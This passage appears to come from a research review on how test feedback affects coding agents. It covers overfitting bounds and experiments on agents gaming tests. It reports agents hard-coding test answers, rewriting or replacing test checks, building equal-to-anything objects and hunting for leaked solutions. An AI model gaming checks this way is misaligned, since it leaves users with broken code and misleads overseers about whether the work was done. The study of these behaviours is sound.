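| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

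GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9. GEPA used most of its attempts only to choose among prompts, and it needed between 79 and 737 training attempts to find its best ones. These counts exclude the calls in which a model rewrites a prompt, so they overstate how much computation is saved.

The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents the system had missed, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's lead was largest on these two benchmarks, at 19.0 and 13.7 points. GEPA was 0.7 points ahead on one mathematics benchmark and six points behind on the other.

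The starting prompts may also have favored GEPA. In HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search only asked for a query, given the question and a summary. GEPA's final version adds that the query should look for documents the first search missed. A few sentences can convey such a rule immediately, while GRPO has to make the right behavior more likely through many small updates. Complex mathematical skills may be harder to put into instructions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that written feedback can save attempts when the model lacks a rule it could easily follow, but weaker evidence about skills it has yet to learn.

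The main comparison included no programming benchmark, but Agrawal, Tan and colleagues ran early tests on kernels, small programs that must run fast on specialized chips. For one kind of AMD chip, GPT-4o's kernels used an average of 4.3 percent of the chip's vector-processing capacity after up to ten revisions with feedback. Adding passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.3 percent. GEPA, whose feedback could also include manual passages related to each error, reached 30.5 percent. GEPA searched for better kernels on the same tasks that determined the score, so the result does not show how well its prompts would work on new tasks.

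### Feedback against a fresh attempt

In *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, a student project at Stanford, Yao (2026) compared several kinds of feedback with fresh attempts on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Like Olausson and colleagues, Yao gave the fresh attempts the same budget as the attempts with feedback.

Yao gave a Qwen model with half a billion parameters one retry for each of 800 failed attempts. In the feedback conditions, the prompt included the failed attempt and a message about it. In the control condition, the model started over without either.

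| Message | Average length in tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh attempt) | 0 | 6.88% |
| Specific error, such as the value reached and the target | 10 | 4.75% |
| "The answer is incorrect. Try again." | 6 | 4.25% |
| Specific error from a different failed attempt | 10 | 3.75% |
| Type of error | 10 | 2.88% |
| Value, target, difference and advice to search for another expression | 46 | 2.50% |

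Fresh attempts did best, and attempts given the longest message did worst. Fresh attempts also had shorter prompts, so counting tokens would increase their advantage. Across the main run and two smaller repeats, fresh attempts solved 100 of 1,300 puzzles, while attempts given the specific error solved 56. In the main run, the difference between real and mismatched error messages was only eight puzzles, too small to show that the model used their content.

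Yao then trained separate copies of the model on the successes from different conditions and tested them without feedback. The chance of solving a puzzle on the first try rose from 8.6 percent to 16.8 percent after training on successful fresh attempts, and to 10.8 percent after training on successful repairs that used the specific error. The fresh attempts produced more successes to train on, which may explain part of the difference.

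About 98 percent of the model's original failures were valid expressions with the wrong value. Reporting that value gives the model little new information, since it could calculate the value from its own expression, and the difference from the target doesn't show which operation to change. Larger models might make better use of this feedback. A failing test for a program can also reveal a requirement that the agent has misunderstood, whereas the rules and target of a Countdown puzzle are already in the prompt.

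## Overfitting to the tests that supply the feedback

A failing test can correct an agent's misunderstanding of a task, but it also reveals part of the test suite. An agent that reads that [[1, 3], [3, 5]] should give 1, 5 can learn the general rule that touching intervals merge. It also learns that the suite contains this input. The agent might then add a check that joins two touching intervals only when the list contains exactly two. This could be an honest attempt at a repair, and it passes the test, but it fails on longer lists.

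A pass-fail result reveals less than diagnostic feedback, but an agent can still overfit to it. If the agent keeps trying until a draft passes, it may stop at one with a mistake that the tests don't detect.

### How much the feedback can reveal

A theorem by Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, limits this kind of overfitting. Suppose the visible tests are n independent draws from a large population of possible tests. The gap is the program's pass rate on the visible tests minus its expected pass rate on new tests from the same population. Averaged over random draws of the visible tests,

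gap ≤ √(I / (2n))

Here I is the mutual information between the visible tests and the final program, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

If the agent learns about the tests only through feedback messages, the mutual information I is at most the total information in those messages. With 50 tests and one pass-fail verdict in each of ten rounds, that is at most ten bits, or 6.93 nats, so the average gap is at most √(6.93/100), about 0.26. With 200 bits per round, or 25 characters of plain text, the formula gives 3.7, which guarantees nothing because a gap between two pass rates can never exceed 1.

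| Feedback in each of ten rounds | Limit with 50 tests | Limit with 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail verdict (1 bit) | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Number of tests passed (under 6 bits for 50 tests) | 0.63 | – |
| Message of 200 bits | None | 0.83 |

The guarantee no longer limits overfitting once the feedback reaches about 2.9 bits per test. If the agent stops at its first pass, ten rounds can produce only 11 different sequences of verdicts, which carry less than 3.5 bits in total. This lowers the limit for 50 tests to 0.15.

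A loose bound allows for overfitting but doesn't imply that it will happen. If a 200-bit message leads the agent to write "<=", the interval function passes every visible and hidden test, so the gap is zero. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the extreme case of a learner whose output is a fixed function of continuous data. The mutual information can then be infinite, making the bound useless even if the learner does well on new data.

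Xu and Raginsky split the expected error on new data into the error on the visible data plus the gap between the two. A function that fails every test, visible or hidden, has no gap, so a small gap does not show that a program is good. Detailed feedback can widen the gap and still produce better programs if it reduces the visible error by more than it widens the gap.

Real test suites rarely meet the theorem's conditions. One developer's tests may all miss the same cases, so they are not independent draws. Hidden tests may cover different behavior from the visible ones by design, as in SpecBench. An agent that can open the test file also gets information that a count of feedback messages leaves out.

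### The Ladder and one-bit feedback

Organizers of machine-learning competitions face a similar problem, because participants submit predictions repeatedly and see a public score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant could exploit those scores without learning anything about the task. The participant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote does well on the examples used to compute the public score but no better than chance on any others.

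Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so for most submissions the submitter learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. With k submissions and n examples, the attack can cause an error on an ordinary leaderboard that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which increases very slowly with k.

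In a simulated attack on 4,000 examples, the ordinary leaderboard became very inaccurate, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. But when Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. The participants had overfitted very little, even though the scores made it possible.

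Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's feedback to a single bit. They had agents based on Claude Opus improve machine-learning models on eight datasets, for tasks such as image classification and language modeling. After each submission, an agent received either a numerical score on validation data or one bit indicating whether the model beat the previous best.

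On separate holdout data, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with full scores on all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, the one-bit agents' validation and holdout results differed by at most 1.9 percentage points. The agents with full scores showed no clear overfitting either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these agents did not need full scores, but it does not show that withholding them prevented overfitting.

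The validation sets also had at least 5,000 examples each, far more than most test suites have tests. For three tests, about the average for a requested change in SWE-bench Verified, the formula allows an average gap of up to 0.34 after one bit of feedback.

Bertran and colleagues induced overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score at all costs. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. A fresh agent given only a 128-token summary of the strategy, and no validation data, failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. It also failed to reproduce six of the other 64. A summary that short can describe a good general strategy, but it can't contain thousands of memorized examples.

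If the feedback contains the correct answers, agents can also memorize them without any such instruction. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write software that finds Quran verses in speech transcripts. Each agent did three runs of up to an hour. After each experiment, a report listed the correct verses for the recordings the software had got wrong. Codex's final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

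In a second study, the researchers removed the answers from the reports, held out 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents about the split, and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coded numbers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is unclear how much removing the answers contributed.

In the second study, Codex's average error rose from about 0.02 on the recordings it had worked with to 0.085 on new ones, while Claude Code's rose from 0.07 to 0.12. These figures exclude one large error by Codex on a recording that contained no recitation. Codex's error rose slightly more, but Codex was still better at finding and separating verses in new recordings.

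### Revising patches to real projects

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, by researchers at IBM, measured overfitting when a system revises software patches using tests that a model wrote. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a system called Agentless wrote a patch and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the bug report. If the patch failed this test, a model reviewed the results and chose whether to revise the code or the test, for up to 15 rounds, without seeing the official tests.

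One Django task was to display JSON data with double quotes instead of Python's single quotes. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch converted values to JSON and displayed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed a hidden test that required a value JSON cannot represent to be displayed in its Python form.

The researchers counted a patch as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed an official test or broke existing behavior. The table gives the percentage of patches passing the generated test that were overfitted.

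| Model | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed the tests that supplied the feedback, but 14 of those were overfitted. Claude's first patches for these tasks had failed, so the tasks were probably harder than average, which could explain part of the high rate of overfitting. The other eight patches also passed the hidden tests. One of the eight had already passed them before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five tasks.

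The researchers repeated the revisions while giving the model less information, to see whether that would help. In one version, they hid the test but kept hints such as the line of code that seemed to be at fault. In another, they gave the model only a pass-fail flag. The next table covers only the patches that began to pass after revision.

| Information for revision | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, overfitted | GPT-4o, overfitted |
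|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| Hints only | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Pass-fail flag only | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

Claude had the lowest overfitting rate with only the flag, while GPT-4o had the lowest rate when it could see the test. With samples this small, one patch changes a rate by about five to seven points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Withholding information reduced the number of correct repairs from eight to six for Claude and from nine to five for GPT-4o.

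Better tests made a larger difference. When the researchers revealed the official tests, only 5.8 percent of Claude's passing patches and 11.3 percent of GPT-4o's broke existing behavior. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which counted patches as overfitted if they failed the official tests, because all the passing patches here pass those tests.

### More overfitting and more correct programs

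*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of secure programming, separates the effects of feedback more clearly. Five models worked on 31 small Python tasks, and the tests checked both that a program worked and that it resisted attacks. The hidden tests covered different behavior from the visible ones, such as an attack with a differently encoded web address. The conditions with feedback started from the same 465 drafts as the condition without it and allowed up to two revisions. In a further condition, the models could read all the visible tests before writing anything.

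| Information for the model | Passed visible tests | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Raw output from failed tests | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Up to two selected failures, with descriptions | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |
| All visible tests from the start, no revision | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |

With raw output as feedback, 147 more programs passed the visible tests, but 37 of these, or 25 percent, failed the hidden ones. Feedback therefore increased the rate of overfitting, and a pass after feedback was weaker evidence of a correct program than a pass on the first draft. Feedback also increased the number of correct programs. Raw output repaired 83 programs that had failed the hidden tests and broke three that had passed them, while selected failures repaired 80 and broke none.

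Showing the model the visible tests from the start improved results on the hidden tests in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and worsened them in two. In one of those two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all the visible tests every time but failed hidden tests in 18 percent of cases. Further rounds of feedback could not have helped, because there were no visible failures to report. None of the study's differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the exact rates are uncertain.

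Overfitting may also depend on how an agent works. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, compared SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each action, with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On 17 to 26 percent of the tasks for which SWE-agent wrote a patch, the patch passed the agent's own test but failed the official ones. The figure for Agentless was 4 to 5 percent.

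These rates are percentages of all tasks, while IBM's are percentages of the patches that passed the generated test. Claude's 50 overfitted patches in the IBM study would be about 11 percent of all 449 tasks, instead of 21.8 percent. An agent can also get a low rate on Ceka and colleagues' measure by rarely passing its own test, so the comparison does not show that a fixed workflow makes a passing test more trustworthy.

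### Visible tests and newer agents

Recent agents still have trouble judging their work by their tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents including Claude Opus 5.5 add features to software in several stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the new feature passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time. At stages where the agents' own tests passed in some attempts and failed in others, the hidden pass rate was 52.9 percent for the attempts that passed and 47.9 percent for those that failed. Much of this problem may come from poor tests, but the benchmark does not measure whether repeated feedback made agents overfit their code to the tests.

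*AgentSWE* (2026) gives more direct evidence of narrow code. In its tasks, coding agents build or improve other agents, using feedback on visible cases. The researchers found code fitted to particular visible cases in 14 of 25 optimization runs and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered a result. The task descriptions stated the requirements that the hidden cases tested, so the agents had enough information to write more general code.

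*OWE-Bench* (2026) points out that a gap between visible and hidden scores may also arise because the hidden cases are harder. For a task on designing concrete buildings, it compared the agents' gap with that of the best-known designs on the same cases. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 in reward, but about half of this excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. Liang and colleagues' comparison is less open to this objection because every condition used the same visible and hidden tests.

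### Feedback during training

In all these experiments, the agents revised code while their weights stayed fixed, so training may have different effects. A special case for [[1, 3], [3, 5]] is useless on the next programming task, so training on varied tasks could discourage such narrow fixes. But training could also reinforce a general habit of writing code that satisfies weak tests.

The small amount of information in each pass-fail reward offers little protection against overfitting when a training run collects many of them. Each of Li and colleagues' runs collected about 223 verdicts per problem. Even if a model passes only once in a hundred attempts, each verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, which adds up to about 18 bits per problem. At that level, the bound guarantees nothing if each problem counts as one independent sample.

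*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports signs of overfitting in models trained on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench. The gains from GRPO did not carry over to other programming benchmarks, while two methods that focus on failed attempts kept clear gains. One possible reason is that GRPO also reinforces incorrect programs that happen to pass the tests, whereas failing a valid test proves that a program is wrong.

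To test richer feedback directly, researchers would train some code agents with pass-fail verdicts and others with test output on the same tasks, then compare their results on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues' main coding experiment used the same problems for training and validation, so it was not a direct test of this kind.

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on text games. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to play ten related games in a row, such as guessing numbers that always came from the same small set. Between games, the model received either a success-or-failure result alone or that result and the true answer. The reward formula was the same in both cases.

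Models trained with only success or failure as feedback scored higher on average across four test conditions than models trained with the true answers. The latter lost 0.509 points, out of about ten, when the answers were no longer available, apparently because they had come to rely on them. Such reliance is a different problem from overfitting to particular tests, and the result may not carry over to code.

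Richer feedback in training does not have to create this dependence. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* presents two methods that give the model critiques during training but not at test time. One uses self-distillation, and the other trains the model to predict the critiques. Both outperformed the baselines across the study's benchmarks, so at least some of what the models learned from the critiques remained useful without them.

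## Does test feedback make agents cheat more?

Feedback can affect how often agents game the verifier, as well as how often their code overfits. It could make gaming more common in three ways. A message can reveal what the agent has to fake, repeated failure can lead the agent to look for a shortcut, and training can reinforce shortcuts that pass. Several experiments are relevant, but hardly any change the content of the feedback while holding everything else fixed.

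### What a message gives away

As the interval function showed, a failing input and its expected output are all an agent needs to write a special case.

Agents can sometimes cheat using only the test inputs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The agent's "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that output the stored result. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

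Hard-coding answers rarely helps on tests the agent hasn't seen. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 programs by a model trained with the share of tests passed as its reward. Of these, 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and four others returned a constant or a similar guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution. These shortcuts appeared in 8.6 percent of the programs, but the hidden tests kept them from inflating the model's score.

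A message that reveals only part of the answer can also help an agent cheat, because the agent can try to match that part. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An agent that had learned the first six characters of the correct answer made up a constant and used it to compute a chain of SHA hashes, which turn any input into a scrambled string. The result began with the right six characters, and the benchmark gave the agent credit.

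If those six characters were hexadecimal digits, as is usual for a hash, a random constant would match them all about once in 17 million tries. A match by luck is very unlikely, but a short program could try that many constants. Luo and colleagues conclude that the agent fitted its output to the clue instead of doing the intended computation.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

It can be hard to tell whether an agent that passes its tests has solved the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the task description, so any agent that passes must have cheated.

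They altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes the expected output of a single test. For the interval function, a changed test might require [[1, 3], [3, 5]] to stay separate, while the description and the other two tests of touching intervals still require merging. A correct program would fail the changed test, but one with an exception for that input would pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected output, so the same call must return two different results.

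Claude Sonnet 4 made these changes to 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the reference repair or an empty patch could pass. The agents could read and edit the test files, but were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Two of the more elaborate cheats depended on knowing what the test checked. In a conflicting Django task, an error code had to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped it in an object that counts as equal to any string. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function detect the test's input and return a different answer on the second call.

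Zhong and colleagues studied feedback by comparing a single submission with repeated submissions, in which the agent received a report on the failed tests each time. The table gives averages over all the models they tested.

| Submissions | Passes on ordinary SWE-bench tasks | Cheating on conflicting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 33% |
| Several, with feedback | 83% | 38% |

The agents could open the test files in both conditions, so the extra cheating is unlikely to have come from answers revealed in the reports. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Alternatively, agents that meant to cheat from the start may have had more chances to succeed at it. The experiment changed the number of tries and the feedback together, so it can't show which mattered.

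The two increases also can't be compared directly, because they come from different tasks. If a tenth of a developer's tasks had contradictory tests, then for every 100 tasks, repeated submissions would add about 2.7 passes on ordinary tasks and 0.5 cheats. Some of the passes on ordinary tasks may also be cheats. When the researchers read a selection of ordinary passes that a monitoring model had flagged, most involved real cheating attempts.

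### Hidden tests and a way to stop

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that wrote unusually flexible code to cope with tests they couldn't see. But the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because using tests is also a legitimate way to find out what the code should do.

Making the test files read-only restored the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. It prevented the most cheating in models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing the tests. It did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or objects that compare as equal to everything, because an agent can put those in its own code after reading the tests.

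Another remedy was to let agents flag a task for a human, which ended the session at once. The tests and the agents' access to them stayed the same. In the main experiments, an agent that failed had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, even if it had noticed that the task was impossible. With the option to flag, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

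For the OpenAI models, much of the cheating depended on having no accepted way to give up. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When told to stop at a flawed test and not to shape the code to fit it, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 33 percent. These changes are far larger than the five points associated with repeated submissions, though the rates are for models from 2025.

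### When honest work stalls

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides more recent evidence that agents turn to shortcuts when they get stuck. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read the code and propose a solution but not change any files. Gui blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code, so there was no answer to find.

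Nearly every model looked for an existing solution. The agents typically began with an honest analysis and started searching when it stalled. In one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a timing bug in a Linux network driver when it searched the disk for another copy of the driver, checked the repository for later changes and tried to reach kernel.org. It found nothing and wrote its own plan.

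No model searched for an answer on two of the easiest tasks, which were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a file-type label. More models tended to try on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 essentially never searched for answers. It only queried installed packages while working on a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Some of the behavior counted against other models, such as listing installed libraries, may also be ordinary engineering. The study gives no overall rate and leaves out the GPT models, which did not work with its software.

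The agents couldn't modify the code, so they had no failing patch to get feedback on. Apparently, they started the search just because they were stuck. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers, but this remains a hypothesis because the study did not train any models.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with agents cheating more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Both results can be right. Every ImpossibleBench task is impossible to solve honestly, so the original difficulty mostly affects how hard it is to understand the code well enough to cheat. In Gui's experiment, honest work is more likely to stall on a difficult task.

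### Following a test that is wrong

An agent can also follow misleading feedback without trying to cheat. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming-contest problems and made two visible tests wrong on each by swapping their expected outputs. After every draft, the model was shown one visible test it had failed and could revise its program. The hidden tests were still correct.

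All six models lost accuracy over eight rounds of revision. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, steadily improved on the original problems but steadily got worse on the altered ones. GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test, then changed it back when the next message came from a correct test.

Chen and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but for most of the models, the most common error was what they call semantic drift, in which the model concluded that it had misread the problem and began solving a different one. With the interval function, a model might conclude from a swapped test that touching intervals should stay separate, then put the wrong "<" back throughout without adding a special case. Few people would call that mistake about the task cheating. Hard-coding the wrong answer is closer to gaming, and it was relatively rare in most models.

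Training changed that for one of them. The researchers trained two eight-billion-parameter models to revise programs using test feedback that was nearly always right. They then trained other copies with additional examples in which the feedback was wrong. The reward still came from the correct hidden tests, so the model was rewarded for keeping a correct program when the feedback marked it as wrong. The table shows how many errors GPT-5 attributed to following the altered tests.

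| Model | Before training | Trained on ordinary feedback | Also trained on wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B, all errors | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| R1-Distill 8B, hard-coded answers | 9 | 40 | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B, all errors | 229 | 855 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B, hard-coded answers | 73 | 435 | 15 |

Because these are counts rather than rates, part of the increase in the middle column may come from the trained model writing more correct programs that bad feedback can then spoil. The last two columns are easier to compare because both versions had learned to program about equally well. Over eight rounds with altered tests, accuracy fell from 47.0 to 41.4 percent for the version of Qwen given ordinary training, but rose 2.8 points to 50.5 percent for the version whose training included wrong feedback.

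This training appears to have taught Qwen to check a message against the task description, which Tao and colleagues' repair agent did not learn to do. But Qwen also did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept valid corrections.

### Partial credit and the spread of a shortcut

The agents' weights stayed fixed in the experiments on impossible tasks. During training, however, a shortcut that passes the tests can spread to later tasks, and the form of the reward might affect how fast it spreads. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) compared an all-or-nothing reward with one proportional to the share of tests passed. The model could earn the full reward under either scheme by replacing the function that ran the tests.

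The model found the exploit equally early with or without proportional rewards. With them, it took slightly longer to use the exploit widely, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end, the amount of gaming was almost the same, and the model trained with proportional rewards was only slightly better at solving problems honestly.

Wong and colleagues attribute the delay to the advantages that the first successful cheats received. Suppose one of 16 attempts replaces the test function and the other 15 are honest but wrong. Under an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +3.87 and every honest attempt −0.26. Now suppose the reward is proportional, and five of the honest attempts pass 30 percent of the tests, five pass 60 percent and five pass 90 percent. The cheat's advantage falls to +1.46, and the best honest attempts get +1.07.

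The cheat still has the highest score in the group, so training keeps favoring it. Partial credit also rewards other attempts, but this only reduces the cheat's advantage early in training. The result is for an exploit that passes every test at once. It may not hold for answers hard-coded one at a time, since only a proportional reward gives credit for each one. X-Coder's hard-coded samples appeared under a proportional reward, but that study didn't include an all-or-nothing reward for comparison.

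### A habit that carries over to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues studied whether a model that learns to cheat in one setting will also cheat in another. Their environment uses the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target, and another with the code that checks the answer. It can write a correct expression, change the puzzle to an easier one, or rewrite the check so that it always passes.

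The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 puzzles and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 percent, had passed by cheating. The researchers then trained several models to imitate all the kept solutions, and afterward used reinforcement learning with an essentially pass-fail reward.

Two of eight models learned to cheat without the imitation stage. When the stage was included, some models that had not cheated before began to do so within 100 updates. Qwen2.5 7B eventually cheated on 96 percent of the puzzles, although Llama 3.1 8B remained near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the Qwen model almost never cheated and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, its best result in the study.

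The pass-fail reward was the same in both cases. It greatly increased cheating that models had first learned from a few examples. Two models learned to cheat without those examples, so reinforcement learning alone can also be enough to cause it.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests each. They used a judge model to flag programs that copied values from those tests or returned fixed answers. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as cheating rose from 4 percent before any training to 41 percent afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for the general Qwen2.5 model. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 percent after imitation and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

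On the puzzles, the general Qwen2.5 model had rewritten the check, but on HumanEval the models hard-coded answers to the visible tests. They had apparently learned a general tendency to pass by any available means. The judge agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain increases this large.

### Weak tests without an obvious exploit

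Ordinary test suites usually have a less dramatic flaw. They accept some incorrect programs that were honest attempts at the task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models learn to exploit these accepted errors. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and criteria before collecting the results.

Zhang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, using pass-fail rewards. One version was rewarded based on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated each run five times.

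On new problems, the model trained with the larger test suites scored 0.20 points higher. The statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Throughout training, around 15 percent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests.

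The weak tests rewarded a lot of bad code. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48 percent were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or the program ran out of time. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so the update reinforced only programs of this kind.

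Even so, the model did not repeat a single trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests accepted mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it new ones.

Two other small models gave similar results, and neither showed growth in longer runs of 800 updates. The evidence is weaker for one of them, a Llama model, because the experiment would probably have missed an increase of four percentage points. Larger models or longer training could behave differently.

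How widely a shortcut applies may explain the contrast with Countdown-Code. In Countdown-Code, rewriting the check works on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same behavior. A weak interval test might wrongly accept "<", while a weak sorting test might accept an unrelated mistake. Training on one of these errors does little to help the model pass the other task. If so, an exploit that works on every task, such as editing the test file, would be more dangerous in training than unrelated gaps in the tests.

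### Which comparisons changed the feedback

The experiments above differ in whether they changed the content of the feedback, the agent's access to the tests, or something else.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| One or several submissions (Zhong and colleagues) | Number of tries, together with reports on failures | Access to the test files |
| Open, read-only or hidden tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Access to the test files | Tasks and models |
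| Option to flag a task (Zhong and colleagues) | A way to end the session | Access to the test files |
| Correct or swapped outputs (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the content was true | Kind of message and number of tries |
| All-or-nothing or proportional reward (Wong and colleagues) | The number the optimizer received | The available exploit |
| With or without cheating examples (Khalifa and colleagues) | Examples before reinforcement learning | Pass-fail reward |
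| Original or extra tests (Zhang) | Which programs passed | Pass-fail reward |

None of these experiments compared a pass-fail result with a detailed message while keeping the tests and the number of tries the same. Only two changed the content of the feedback. Chen and colleagues changed whether a message was true, but not how much it revealed. Wong and colleagues changed how much information the reward contained, but the model never reads its reward.

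Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on the ImpossibleBench tasks. No agent would see the test files, and all would get the same number of submissions. After each failure, one group would learn only that it had failed, another would receive the failing input, and a third would receive both that input and the expected output. Special cases would probably be most common in the third group, given how rarely agents cheated successfully when they couldn't see the tests. The size of the difference is unknown, and so is the number of honest repairs the extra detail would make possible.

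### Rates in late 2026

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI made the most recent broad measurements, auditing 3,810 sessions in which an agent passed a benchmark task. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating bore on its grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one violation.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
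|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

Most of the rise and fall on SWE-bench Pro involved agents that found the official repair in the project's version history. Across all five benchmarks in the audit, such violations fell from 84 for GPT-5.6-Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra, and from 33 for Fable 5 to seven for Fable 5.1. The highest rates therefore have little to do with test feedback, because these agents had access to the answer itself.

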